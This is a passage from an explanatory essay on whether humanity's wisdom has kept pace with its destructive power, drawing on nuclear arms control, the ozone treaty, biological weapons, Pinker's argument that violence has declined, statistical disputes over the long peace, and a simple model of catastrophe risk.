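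Protection has improved too. Ord notes that before Covid, the fastest vaccine development had taken ten years, and several Covid vaccines were ready within one. He still worries about the growing number of people who could make a pathogen, for the same reason as in the example of a million people who could each build a weapon.

The Doomsday Clock combines all these dangers into one number. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026) explains that its Science and Security Board sets the Clock every year in consultation with a board of sponsors that includes eight Nobel laureates. On 27 January 2026, the board moved the Clock four seconds closer to midnight, to 85 seconds, the closest it has been since its creation in 1947. According to the University of Chicago's *Doomsday Clock ticks down to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026* (2026), the reasons included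 expiring nuclear treaties, climate change, AI and disinformation.

The Clock expresses expert opinion, and no formula connects its seconds to a probability. Newsday (2026) called the Bulletin a "science-oriented advocacy group", and its members want leaders to act. The Clock also doesn't track destructive power. It stood at 17 minutes to midnight at the end of the Cold War, according to the Associated Press' *'Doomsday Clock' moves closer to midnight* (2026), although the world then had several times as many warheads as it does now. The board moves the hands partly according to whether governments have acted to reduce the dangers, so the Clock is closer to a measure of the wisdom gap than of power alone.

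### Growing power and disputed odds

Premise 1 is well supported if it is about power. In 1940 no government could destroy a city with a single bomb, and now nine can. Far more laboratories can afford to read and write DNA than could in 2000. The number of people who could turn that ability into a weapon is less certain, because prices don't measure skill and nobody has counted the people who have it.

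The probabilities are judgements, and informed people's estimates differ by factors ranging from a few to several hundred. They do agree that human activity is now a greater danger than natural causes. Even the superforecasters put the chance of extinction from all causes by 2100 at more than 200 times the chance from natural causes. The survival record of *Homo sapiens* can't confirm this for nuclear war alone, because it only limits natural risk to below 1 in 870, and Ord's estimate for nuclear war is slightly lower, at 1 in 1,000. The stricter limit from the record of the whole genus does put natural risk below Ord's nuclear estimate, but that estimate is still a guess.

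These probabilities also depend on forecasters' judgements about wisdom. As Williams points out, the tournament asked for estimates with everything taken into account, so participants had to guess which policies governments would adopt. A forecaster who expects governments to respond badly will estimate a higher risk from the same technology. Anyone who cites that estimate to show how much power has grown, and then cites bad government as a further reason for alarm, is counting bad government twice.

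## Whether institutions have kept up with dangerous technology

We can test premise 2, the claim that wisdom has grown more slowly than power, against the record of how governments responded to past dangers, one hazard at a time. For each hazard, the useful facts are when scientists or officials recognised the danger, when governments adopted the first binding control, and whether that control worked.

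| Hazard | Danger recognised | First binding control | Delay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone depletion | 1974: chemists warn about CFCs | 1987: Montreal Protocol | 13 years | Worked: countries have phased out nearly all the chemicals |
| Nuclear testing | 1954: fallout from Bikini | 1963: Partial Test Ban Treaty | 9 years | Partly worked: most open-air tests stopped, underground tests went on |
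| Nuclear proliferation | 1945: Franck Report | 1968: Non-Proliferation Treaty | 23 years | Mostly worked: nine nuclear-armed states |
| Biological weapons | 1916: Romanian police find German anthrax | 1925: ban on use; 1972: ban on possession | 9 and 56 years | Failed for decades: secret Soviet programme |
| Smallpox | Antiquity; vaccine in 1796 | 1807: compulsory vaccination in Bavaria | 11 years after the vaccine | Worked: last natural case in 1977 |
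| Asteroids | 1980: evidence that an impact killed the dinosaurs | 2005: US law telling NASA to search | 25 years | Partly worked: NASA has found nearly all the largest, but missed its 2020 deadline for smaller ones |
| Carbon emissions | 1965: science advisers warn the US president | 1997: Kyoto Protocol | 32 years | Failed so far: fossil-fuel emissions are over 50% above their 1990 level |

The objection that critics made to Ogburn's dates also applies to several of these. For carbon emissions, the delay is 101 years if counted from 1896, when the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated that carbon dioxide would warm the planet, but nine years if counted from 1988, when governments set up the UN's climate panel.

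The length of the delay is also a poor guide to the result. Governments banned the use of biological weapons only nine years after the Romanian discovery, but the ban did not stop Japan from using them in China. NASA got its orders after a much longer delay, but it has found most of the largest asteroids, which are the ones that could end civilization.

The responses to smallpox and asteroids show that rival governments can act together, though both dangers are natural, so neither is a case of institutions lagging behind a technology. A Soviet deputy health minister proposed the global eradication of smallpox in 1958, the Soviet Union supplied much of the vaccine, and an American ran the campaign.

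### The case that institutions kept up

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and frees chlorine. A single chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules, and with less ozone, more of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer reaches the ground. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN's weather agency, issued its first global statement on the risk in 1975 (WMO, 2025). In 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate on research but did not require them to cut CFCs. The Montreal Protocol followed in September 1987. By then scientists had discovered the Antarctic ozone hole but had not yet proved that CFCs caused it.

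The first version of the protocol was weak, requiring countries only to halve their production of the main CFCs by the end of the century. But it also set up regular meetings at which governments could tighten the limits as the evidence came in, and in 1990 they agreed to stop production altogether. Poorer countries got ten more years and a fund to help pay for the change. Members also stopped trading in CFCs with countries that stayed out. In the arms race model, each side is tempted by the reward for building a weapon while the other refrains. The trade rule removed most of the equivalent reward for making CFCs while everyone else gave them up.

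Every country has ratified the treaty. Ozone-depleting chemicals over Antarctica peaked around 2000 and have since fallen about a third of the way back to their level before the ozone hole, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty, reported in November 2026 that countries had phased out 99.5 per cent of these chemicals. A 2022 scientific assessment projected that the ozone layer would return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. The full report of NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) will replace it at the end of the year.

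The Antarctic ozone hole was nevertheless the largest in a decade in 2026. In ABC Audio's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026), American government scientists blamed an unusually strong ring of winds around the pole, and one of them estimated that the hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if the chemicals were still at their 2000 peak. A more worrying problem is that the treaty largely exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as raw material for other products. Emissions of these feedstocks, along with debris from spacecraft, could delay recovery by up to a decade, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026).

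The treaty also needs continual upkeep. Member governments meeting in Kigali in November 2026 agreed on $695 million for the fund over three years, $335 million of it left over from earlier years. According to the Ozone Secretariat, they could not agree on how to fill gaps in the network of monitoring stations or on measures against illegal trade. Atmospheric measurements still indicate higher emissions of HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas that the treaty also covers, than countries report.

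The slow spread of nuclear weapons is the second success that defenders of institutions cite. Kennedy (1963), in *The President's News Conference*, told reporters on 21 March that he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975. He said a president in the 1970s might face as many as 25. The actual number in 1975 was five to seven, depending on whether one counts India, which had tested one device, and Israel, which has never admitted to having nuclear weapons. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, count nine nuclear powers today.

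Kennedy qualified his figures with "unless we are successful" because he was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests, though people often quote them as a failed forecast. Governments signed a partial ban less than five months later. It still allowed underground tests, and China, which had not signed, exploded its first bomb the following year.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty probably did more. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections, and in return the five that had tested a bomb by 1967 promised to share civilian nuclear technology and to negotiate towards disarmament. South Africa dismantled its six bombs and joined the treaty. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea left in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Alliances deserve some of the credit, since the United States pressed Taiwan and South Korea to abandon their nuclear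 weapons programmes and protected both. Kennedy may also have overestimated how many governments wanted the bomb. Even so, dozens of countries could have built one and did not, which suggests that institutions achieved something.

In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), the political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues that fear of retaliation can't explain why the United States didn't use nuclear weapons against enemies that had none, as in Vietnam and in the Gulf War of 1991. She studied the records of American decisions and found that officials increasingly treated nuclear weapons as something a civilized country doesn't use.

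Her best evidence is that some officials resented the taboo. In March 1953, during the Korean War, President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed at a National Security Council meeting that the "tabu" on atomic weapons would have to be destroyed. They failed, so the taboo probably constrained them to some degree. It had grown up within a decade of Hiroshima without any treaty, which is a good answer to Einstein's complaint that modes of thinking had not changed.

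The nuclear taboo may be weaker among the public. The political scientists Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino (2017) asked Americans to imagine a war with Iran in which a nuclear strike on a city would kill two million civilians but save 20,000 American soldiers. A clear majority approved of the strike. People might respond differently in a real war, but the result suggests that restraint depends heavily on officials, who change over time.

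### The case that institutions fell behind

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 was the first treaty to ban an entire class of weapons, but it has no inspection system. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Baruch had wanted to remove that veto from nuclear control.

The Soviet Union was one of the three governments in charge of the convention's paperwork. At about the time it joined, it set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian laboratories and factories that employed tens of thousands of people and developed weapons from diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. A team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson later found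 that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant. Western governments learned how large the programme was only when one of its senior scientists defected in 1989.

The Biological Weapons Convention still has no means of checking whether its members obey it, more than thirty years after it became known that the Soviet Union, one of its founders, had violated it on a huge scale. Inspectors might not have caught the violation. The equipment that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon. The Acheson-Lilienthal group saw the same difficulty in uranium plants, and a laboratory is far easier to hide. The United States gave a similar reason in 2001 when it rejected a draft agreement on inspections after more than six years of negotiation.

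Nuclear near misses also support the argument. In October 1962 the captain of the Soviet submarine B-59 would probably have fired a nuclear torpedo if Vasili Arkhipov had not been aboard. The Soviet government lacked control over the people who held its weapons. Nuclear states have since improved their safeguards. The hotline of 1963 let leaders communicate directly, and the United States fitted many of its weapons with locks that crews could not open without a code from their superiors.

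Another famous near miss came just after midnight on 26 September 1983, when Soviet satellites reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Relations between the two countries were very bad, and three weeks earlier a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people aboard. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the alarm was false. He doubted the warning because a real attack would involve hundreds of missiles, the satellite system was new, and ground radar showed nothing. The satellites had picked up sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

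Petrov did not control any missiles, and Soviet leaders might have waited for radar to confirm a warning before they fired. Still, the incident shows how much faster governments had to judge warnings. Bombers had needed hours to reach their targets, which left time to check a report. Missiles could arrive in half an hour or less, so a government had to tell a reflection from an attack within minutes. Russia had the same problem in January 1995, when radar operators mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible American missile and officers activated President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase. Norway had announced the launch weeks before, but nobody had told the radar crew.

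Arms control has gone backwards. New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers each, and gave each side the right to inspect the other. It expired on 5 February 2026. The two countries have no formal arms control treaty for the first time since the 1970s, according to *Садитесь, тройка!*, an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. A few Cold War agreements remain in force, such as one from 1971 on preventing accidental war, but they reduce misunderstandings and don't limit weapons.

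Russia offered to keep to New START's warhead limits for another year if the United States did the same. Moscow says it received no reply, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*. Kommersant attributes the lack of interest to American reluctance to accept limits while China builds up its forces. Two days after the treaty lapsed, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, discussed reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. Such a deal would have run out in August.

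The American government wants any new nuclear arms treaty to include China. China has little reason to join, since it has more than 600 warheads while the United States and Russia have over 5,000 each, as Daily Sabah's *Trump, Xi, Putin end historic trilateral with 'peace declaration'* points out. Russia wants British and French weapons to count too, and France has announced that it will enlarge its arsenal and stop publishing how many warheads it has.

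On 19 November 2026 the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen. According to Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), they agreed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no limits or dates. Officials had kept expectations low, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026). Daryl Kimball, head of the Arms Control Association, told reporters that the meeting could at best begin a process leading to sustained negotiations.

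Governments have endorsed the same statement about nuclear war and then acted very differently. In 1985, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought," which is close to what the Russell-Einstein Manifesto asked governments to accept. They went on to sign a treaty that eliminated a whole class of missiles. The five oldest nuclear powers repeated the statement in January 2022, and seven weeks later Russia, one of the five, invaded Ukraine and put its nuclear forces on higher alert.

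The treaty's expiry explains only part of what has happened to arsenals. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of Covid, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the number of usable warheads worldwide rose by about 130 during 2025, while the treaty was still formally in force. SIPRI describes a broader change, in which governments rely more on nuclear weapons and are reversing decades of reductions. Countries tightened the ozone treaty for decades after its weak first version, but the nuclear limits depended on two governments renewing their agreement and lapsed when they didn't.

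### Wisdom or luck

No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, 81 years ago. If the chance of nuclear use each year is p, the chance of 81 years without it is (1 − p)^81.

| Annual risk | Chance of 81 quiet years |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1.6% |
| 2% | 19% |
| 1% | 44% |
| 0.1% | 92% |

A steady risk of 5 per cent a year is therefore hard to believe. A risk of 1 per cent a year is still plausible, since it would have produced a record like ours almost half the time, but it would make nuclear use more likely than not over the next century, at 63 per cent. Someone who began by thinking annual risks of 1 per cent and 0.1 per cent equally likely should now give the lower figure a 68 per cent chance. The record is therefore real evidence for the lower risk, but far from proof that governments have the danger under control.

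The risk has also varied over time. Kennedy's adviser Theodore Sorensen reported that the president put the odds of war during the Cuban missile crisis between one in three and even. If they were one in three, those two weeks carried as much risk as 40 years at 1 per cent a year. Most of the risk may have come from a few such episodes rather than from the quiet decades between them.

Another problem is that only survivors can examine the record. Imagine 1,000 planets like Earth, each with a 1 per cent annual chance of nuclear war. After 81 years, about 443 would have had no nuclear war. If every nuclear war killed everyone, only those 443 planets would still have historians, and all of them would see a record without nuclear war, just as they would if there had been no danger. Philosophers disagree about how much anyone can learn from such a record, because some of them count being alive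 as evidence that the risk was low.

But most nuclear wars would leave survivors. If a government used one bomb on a battlefield, almost everyone on Earth would survive, as they did after Hiroshima. Many people on the 557 unlucky planets would then be alive to study what went wrong, so anyone who found a clean record could fairly count it as good news. The survivorship problem therefore barely weakens the claim that a taboo restrains the use of single weapons, but it does weaken any inference from the clean record about the risk of a war that kills everyone.

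The evidence about why nuclear bombs stayed unused points to both wisdom and luck. The hotline and the locks count as wisdom because people created them to prevent a war. So does the survival of the taboo, which Eisenhower failed to get rid of, because people accepted restraint they found inconvenient. Petrov is a mixed case, since his judgement was sound but no rule guaranteed that an officer with his doubts would be on duty. Arkhipov's presence on B-59 was luck. Governments did learn from the Cuban missile crisis, which supports the optimists, but they could do so only because it ended well.

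### What the successes share

The hazards that institutions handled well tended to have few producers, cheap substitutes and visible harm. CFCs had all three. A few chemical companies made most of the world's supply. The American firm DuPont, which made about a quarter of it, dropped its opposition to limits in 1986 as it worked on replacements. Satellite images then showed the public the Antarctic ozone hole, which few people could have pictured from a graph.

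The test ban depended most on whether other countries could detect a test. Open-air explosions scatter fallout that can be detected from far away. Checking for underground tests required inspectors on the ground, and in March 1963 Kennedy was still arguing with the Soviet Union over whether to have seven inspections a year or three. The two governments reached a treaty by leaving out underground tests. With proliferation, the main obstacle is getting enriched uranium or plutonium, which requires large plants that few countries have. Many allies also relied on an American promise of protection instead of building their own bomb. Smallpox was easier to eradicate because it caused an unmistakable rash, infected only humans and could be prevented with a cheap vaccine.

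Carbon dioxide had none of these features when governments first tried to limit it. Billions of people caused the emissions, the substitutes cost more than coal and oil, and much of the harm would come decades later. Solar and wind power have since become cheap, and the outlook for emissions has improved. That fits the explanation, but it also suggests that engineers may deserve more credit than treaties.

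An explanation drawn from seven famous cases could easily be too neat. People chose the cases because something went notably right or wrong, and "few producers" is easier to recognise after a treaty has worked. The Soviet biological programme fits the explanation poorly, because a single government ran it and could have stopped it at any time, but other countries could not see it clearly.

Engineered pathogens look worse on all these counts. The large companies that make DNA to order are still few enough to police, and since 2009 the biggest have voluntarily checked orders for dangerous sequences. But laboratories can now buy benchtop machines that make short pieces of DNA. The basic tools have no substitute, because vaccine research uses them too. The harm stays hidden until people fall ill, and even then scientists may not agree on where the germ came from. Advanced AI still has few leading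 producers, but anyone with a finished model can copy it almost for free.

These features can change, however. The CFC makers had no good replacements in 1974, and they developed them largely because they expected regulation. Governments could detect an engineered pandemic sooner by sequencing the genetic material in sewage, which would reveal an unfamiliar virus before doctors had connected the first cases. The cost of sequencing has fallen so far since 2001 that the main obstacles are now paying for the stations and agreeing to share what they find. The ozone treaty's members, despite four decades of practice, failed to agree on those matters in Kigali.

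## Whether moral understanding has kept up

Governments could phase out CFCs even if people cared no more about strangers than their grandparents did. But wisdom includes choosing good goals, so premise 2 also has to be tested against the history of morals and reasoning. Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, has made the best-known case that morals and reasoning have both improved greatly.

### Pinker's case

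In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), Pinker argues that nearly every kind of violence has declined over the long run, from tribal raids to the beating of children. Murder is one of his best-documented examples. He estimates that the rate in western Europe fell between tenfold and fiftyfold from the late Middle Ages to the twentieth century. In the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries European governments began to give up torturing suspects for confessions, and campaigners turned against slavery, which had been legal in most of the world for most of recorded history. After 1945 the great powers stopped fighting each other directly, and historians call the period since then the long peace. Moral concern then widened to include racial minorities, women, children, gay people and, to some extent, animals.

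According to the Mershon Center's *An End to War?*, Pinker credits the modern state, commerce and cosmopolitanism with favouring empathy, self-control, morality and reason over motives such as revenge and sadism. For example, a state that punishes attackers gives their victims less reason to take revenge, and trade gives people an economic reason to keep their neighbours alive. He doesn't think human nature has become gentler.

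Pinker gives reason a special place because it can widen the other motives. Scores on intelligence tests rose through most of the twentieth century, especially on abstract questions, such as what a dog and a rabbit have in common. He suggests that people who are used to thinking in general categories find it easier to ask how a rule would look to someone on the other side of it. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018) he extends his argument to health, wealth, knowledge and values. He reports that young Muslims in the Middle East now have values about as liberal as those of young western Europeans in the early 1960s.

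The evidence is good for murder in Europe and for the dates of abolition, but much thinner for the distant past. According to *Social complexity is not strongly predictive of indiscriminate killing of wartime enemies*, critics object that Pinker groups together deaths spread over very different areas and periods. He admits, in a passage quoted in *Organized violence as a never-ending story?*, that "we will never really know which was the worst century". The trend in reasoning may also have ended in some places. Norwegian conscripts' test scores began to fall with men born after the mid-1970s. Skill at abstract puzzles also differs from judgement, as the chess example showed.

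### Whether the long peace is a trend

The dispute over war matters most to the wisdom gap, because war is how people would use their most destructive weapons. It is hard to settle statistically because a few enormous wars account for most of the deaths. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, illustrates this with an imaginary America where heights follow the same kind of distribution as war deaths, with the average unchanged. About 180 million people would be 17 centimetres tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone could meet thousands of the tiny people and wrongly conclude that there were no giants.

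Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, studied 565 conflicts and massacres since the year 1 that each killed more than 3,000 people. Conflicts that killed at least five million came about 93 years apart on average, though the gaps varied widely, so they argued that sixty years without one is no evidence of a safer world. If such conflicts arrive at random at that rate, the chance of a sixty-year gap is e^(−60/93), or about 52 per cent. In the abstract they describe their results as conflicting with the claim that violence has declined, but in the text they conclude only that the data are "not in favor (nor against) a structural change in violence".

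Cirillo and Taleb also objected to Pinker's practice of dividing deaths by the world's population. By their middle estimate, the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China killed about 13 million people. Scaled to the world population of 2015, that becomes about 390 million, compared with about 230 million for the Second World War. But the 13 million depends partly on tax censuses, which may have missed survivors because the rebellion left fewer tax collectors to count them. Cirillo and Taleb thought the true figure could be ten times smaller.

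Clauset objects that dividing by population assumes every extra person adds equally to war, so that doubling Canada's population would make a war in Yemen bloodier. Pinker's measure is useful for judging how likely an average person is to die violently, but less useful for judging how likely humanity is to start a war that nobody survives.

In *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars*, Clauset (2018) tested whether chance could explain the long peace, using the 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. He called a war large if it was in the top quarter by battle deaths, which meant at least 26,625. Large wars began about once every 6.2 years before 1940 and once every 12.8 years afterwards. He then simulated many alternative histories, keeping the date of each war but drawing its size at random from the historical list. About 62 per cent of these histories contained a stretch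 at least as long and as peaceful as the one after 1940, even though each war in the model was equally likely to be large.

Clauset also estimated that large wars would have to continue at the slower rate for about another hundred years before the decline counted as a statistically significant trend. He told Nautilus that the figure was 100 to 140 years, and that a model that included who was fighting and why might reduce it. Assuming that nothing has changed, he put the chance of a war with as many battle deaths as the Second World War at 43 per cent over a century.

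It would take another century of data to detect that large wars had become half as common, so the failure to detect a decline now doesn't show that there hasn't been one. Clauset accepts this and says only that any change in the causes of war can't have been dramatic. Pinker discussed the randomness of wars in his own book and said that the decline might not continue. So the statistics neither prove nor refute his claim about war.

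The political scientist Bear Braumoeller disagreed with Pinker more directly. Marginal Revolution's *Frequency of conflict initiation worldwide* (2019) reports his finding in *Only the Dead* that the typical rate at which states started conflicts, leaving out the world wars, quadrupled between 1815 and the end of the Cold War and then fell by more than half. *Trends in International Warfare* reports his research group's conclusion that extremely lethal wars are no less likely now than in the 1930s. He attributed peaceful periods to international orders, such as the nineteenth-century Concert of Europe, in which powerful states agree on how to behave. A review in Law & Liberty points out, however, that these orders make conflict with outsiders more likely.

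A critic writing for the Peace Research Institute Oslo replied that Braumoeller had misrepresented Pinker's argument. According to the critic, Pinker describes an uneven, reversible decline in violence that happened mostly after 1945, as the environment changed and human nature stayed largely the same, and international orders fit easily into that account.

The latest conflict counts support the word "reversible". Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026) records 65 armed conflicts involving at least one state in 2025, the most since its records begin in 1946 and up from the previous record of 61 in 2024 (Uppsala University's *UCDP*, 2025). In 2025, conflicts between states doubled to eight, and organised violence of all kinds killed about 244,600 people, including at least 94,700 in the war in Ukraine. In Sudan, the siege and massacres at El Fasher killed an estimated 60,000, according to Hürriyet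 Daily News' *World conflicts hit peak in 2025* (2026).

Such figures are uncertain and tend to change. The first published count for 2024 was almost 160,000 deaths, but WKNO's *Conflicts are on the rise globally, at the highest level since WWII* (2026) gives 187,000 for the same year. Pinker's defenders can also adjust for population. About 3 in every 100,000 people died in organised violence in 2025, compared with roughly 500 in an average year of the Second World War.

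Both sides can accept those numbers, and the wisdom gap argument rests on a weaker claim than either side makes. If the chance of a very large war has stayed the same since 1823, people have become no better at avoiding such wars while their weapons have become far more destructive. Even if that chance had halved, the improvement would be small compared with the increase in how much destruction one war could cause. Cirillo and Taleb similarly write that humanity now has the technology to kill everyone.

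### Why people think morals are declining

Many people who worry about the gap make the stronger claim that morality is getting worse. Mastroianni and Gilbert tested that belief in *The illusion of moral decline* (*Nature*, 2023). They first collected 177 survey questions that asked 220,772 Americans between 1949 and 2019 whether other people's morals had changed. On 84 per cent of the questions, most people said that morals had declined. The result was almost the same for 58 questions put to 354,120 people in 59 other countries.

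They then looked for survey questions about the present, such as whether people had been treated with respect the day before or had let a stranger go ahead of them in a queue. If morals had declined for decades, the answers should have got worse. The researchers found 107 such questions, which had been put to about 4.5 million Americans between 1965 and 2020. Each had been asked at least twice, ten or more years apart. On average, the year of the survey explained less than 0.3 per cent of the variation in answers.

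Mastroianni and Gilbert suggest that the illusion comes from two biases. News and gossip are mostly about people behaving badly, so the present looks grim, while bad memories fade faster than good ones, so the past looks better than it was. If so, people should see little decline in periods they can't remember. In one experiment, 387 Americans rated how kind, honest, nice and good people were at different times on a seven-point scale. Their ratings averaged 4.27 for the present, 4.96 for the time when they were 20 and 5.13 for the year of their birth, but 5.14 for twenty years before that. A replication with 533 people, Clearer Thinking's *Report #10* (2024), found the same pattern.

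The finding that actual behaviour hasn't changed is less secure. Most of the survey questions about behaviour cover only the years from about 2000 to 2015, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Is There An Illusion Of Moral Decline?*. On one of the few that go back to the 1970s, the share of Americans who thought most people could be trusted fell by a third, from about 45 to 30 per cent. The year explained only 0.8 per cent of the variation in answers, but this measure makes even large trends look small when people answer yes or no. A steady fall from 45 to 30 per cent accounts for a variance of 0.15²/12, or about 0.0019, out of a total of about 0.23, which is 0.8 per cent.

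Just the Social Facts' *Bad to worse?* (2026) raises a similar problem with the first part of the study. The 177 results came from more than 70 different questions, and the analysis did not account for which question people were answering. Answers to one question that was asked many times, about satisfaction with the country's morals and ethics, had clearly become more negative.

The study still undermines the claim that ordinary decency is collapsing, because people report the collapse in every decade and say it began around the time they were born. It doesn't undermine the claim that morality has lagged behind power. If people are about as kind to strangers as they were in 1965, and the world has more nuclear powers and far cheaper genetic engineering, then power has grown while morals have not improved. The surveys also covered honesty, respect and helping with shopping bags, which have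 little to do with how a government handles a nuclear alert.

### Progress that depends on conditions

Wilson thought people had Paleolithic emotions, and Persson and Savulescu thought these were too narrow for the modern world. In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell agree that evolution shaped human morality but deny that evolution fixed its limits. They argue that people inherit a flexible capacity for morality that develops differently in different surroundings. Some water fleas similarly grow a protective helmet only if they sense predators when young.

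On this view, people become hostile to outsiders when their surroundings contain signs that outsiders are dangerous, such as disease, violence or competition for scarce food. When people are safe and fairly prosperous, and have institutions that let strangers deal with each other reliably, they can extend moral concern more widely. For Buchanan and Powell, moral progress includes the abolition of slavery, the recognition of human rights, and cases in which people stop condemning things that harm nobody. This affects how to interpret surveys of moral decline, since someone who was taught in 1940 that sex before marriage was wrong will see decline where Buchanan and Powell might see progress.

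Moral progress can reverse if the conditions it depends on disappear, or if people wrongly believe they have disappeared. Nazi propagandists described Jews as parasites and carriers of disease, the kind of signal that Buchanan and Powell expect to provoke hostility to outsiders.

Their theory implies that some forms of power, such as medicine and economic growth, add to wisdom by helping to create the safety in which wider moral concern develops. But a catastrophe would destroy that safety just when the survivors most needed to cooperate. The theory is hard to test, because rich, safe countries differ from poor, dangerous ones in many other ways.

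### Generations and years

Two German chemists split the uranium atom in December 1938, and the United States tested a bomb six and a half years later. Abolishing slavery took much longer. In 1787, campaigners in London founded a society to end the slave trade. Parliament banned the trade in 1807 and slavery in most of the British Empire in 1833. Brazil, the last country in the Americas to end slavery, did so in 1888.

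Technology made American slavery worse for decades, which counts against Haldane's expectation that science would force morals to improve. The cotton gin, patented in 1794, made slave-grown cotton far more profitable, and the number of enslaved people in the United States rose from about 700,000 in 1790 to almost four million in 1860.

The comparison is not quite fair, though. Abolition took so long partly because slave owners fought to keep what they regarded as property, while the bomb's builders had government funding. Moral change can also be much quicker. According to Gallup, 27 per cent of Americans supported same-sex marriage in 1996 and about 70 per cent did 25 years later. The nuclear taboo formed within a decade, perhaps because only a few governments had to change their minds and they gave up little in peacetime by doing so. Even these changes took longer than building the first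 bomb.

### Factory farming

Pinker counts growing concern for animals as part of moral progress, and there is evidence for it. Bear-baiting has disappeared from most countries, and the European Union has banned small, bare cages for laying hens. But people now slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year, most of them chickens and many of them raised in crowded sheds. Some well-meant changes may have made things worse. It takes well over a hundred chickens to replace the meat of one cow, so a family that switches from beef to chicken causes many more animals to be raised in such sheds.

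Whether this is a counterexample to moral progress depends on how much animal suffering matters. People who think a chicken's pain counts for a good deal can argue that humanity now mistreats more creatures than ever, because machinery, drugs and selective breeding have made it cheap to do so. People who think animals matter little compared with humans will see no decline. A middle position is that concern for animals has grown, but the scale of farming has grown faster. That is a lag in the sense of premise 2, like that of the society whose germ laboratories each became three times as safe while their number increased tenfold. Anyone who cites this lag as evidence has to persuade people who don't share the moral starting point, as Ogburn did with workers' compensation.

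### Whether kinder societies are safer

If Pinker is right about nearly everything, humanity has gained real advantages. People who care about foreigners should be less willing to bomb them, and people who can see both sides of a quarrel should find it easier to reach a treaty. Russell would have recognised these advantages as parts of wisdom.

But nobody can learn to prevent nuclear war the way a city learns to prevent murder, by counting cases every year and keeping the policing that works. Success with common dangers may even make people complacent about rare ones. According to the Mershon Center's *What's preventing next world war?*, Braumoeller said the belief that war is disappearing has given people a false sense of security.

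The murder rate can also fall while the risk of a major war rises unnoticed. Murderers kill roughly 450,000 people a year worldwide, so halving the murder rate would save about 225,000 lives a year. A 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a war that kills a billion people amounts to an average of a million deaths a year. If that chance rose to 1 in 800, the average would rise by 250,000, more than halving the murder rate would save. Newspapers would report the fall in murders, but no record of past wars is long enough to reveal that change in the risk of war.

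## Whether a lag in wisdom leads to catastrophe

Premise 3 is that the gap between power and wisdom raises the risk of catastrophe. The near miss aboard B-59 seems to have resulted as much from bad luck as from any lack of wisdom, but bad luck does far more harm where safeguards are weak. If the crew had needed a code from Moscow to arm the torpedo, the depth charges would have frightened them without bringing anyone closer to nuclear war.

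Premise 3 therefore makes most sense as a claim about the odds of catastrophe. Accidents, false alarms and reckless people will always turn up, but a wiser society lets fewer of them lead to disaster. Humanity's chance of survival depends on how those odds change as power and wisdom both grow.

### A simple model of the gap

The following model is an illustration with invented numbers, not an estimate. Suppose that the hazard rate, the probability per year that a catastrophe happens given that it has not happened yet, is

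h = h0 × power ÷ wisdom

Power and wisdom both start at 1, so h0 is today's hazard, which we can set at 0.1 per cent a year. Power doubles every 20 years. If H is the sum of the yearly hazards over a period, the chance of surviving that period is e^(−H).

| Wisdom doubles every | Hazard after 100 years | Chance of surviving 100 years | Chance of surviving indefinitely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 years | 0.57% a year | 76% | 0 |
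| 20 years | 0.1% a year | 90% | 0 |
| 10 years | 0.003% a year | 97% | 97% |

When wisdom grows more slowly than power, the danger increases over time. The chance of surviving is 76 per cent over one century but only 17 per cent over two. When wisdom keeps pace with power, the hazard stays at 0.1 per cent a year. That seems tolerable over a century, but the chance of surviving a thousand years is 37 per cent, and the chance of surviving ten thousand is about 1 in 22,000. Humanity has a real chance of surviving indefinitely only if wisdom grows faster than power, and if it grows only slightly faster, that chance is still low. If the ratio of power to wisdom halved every thousand years, it would be about 24 per cent.

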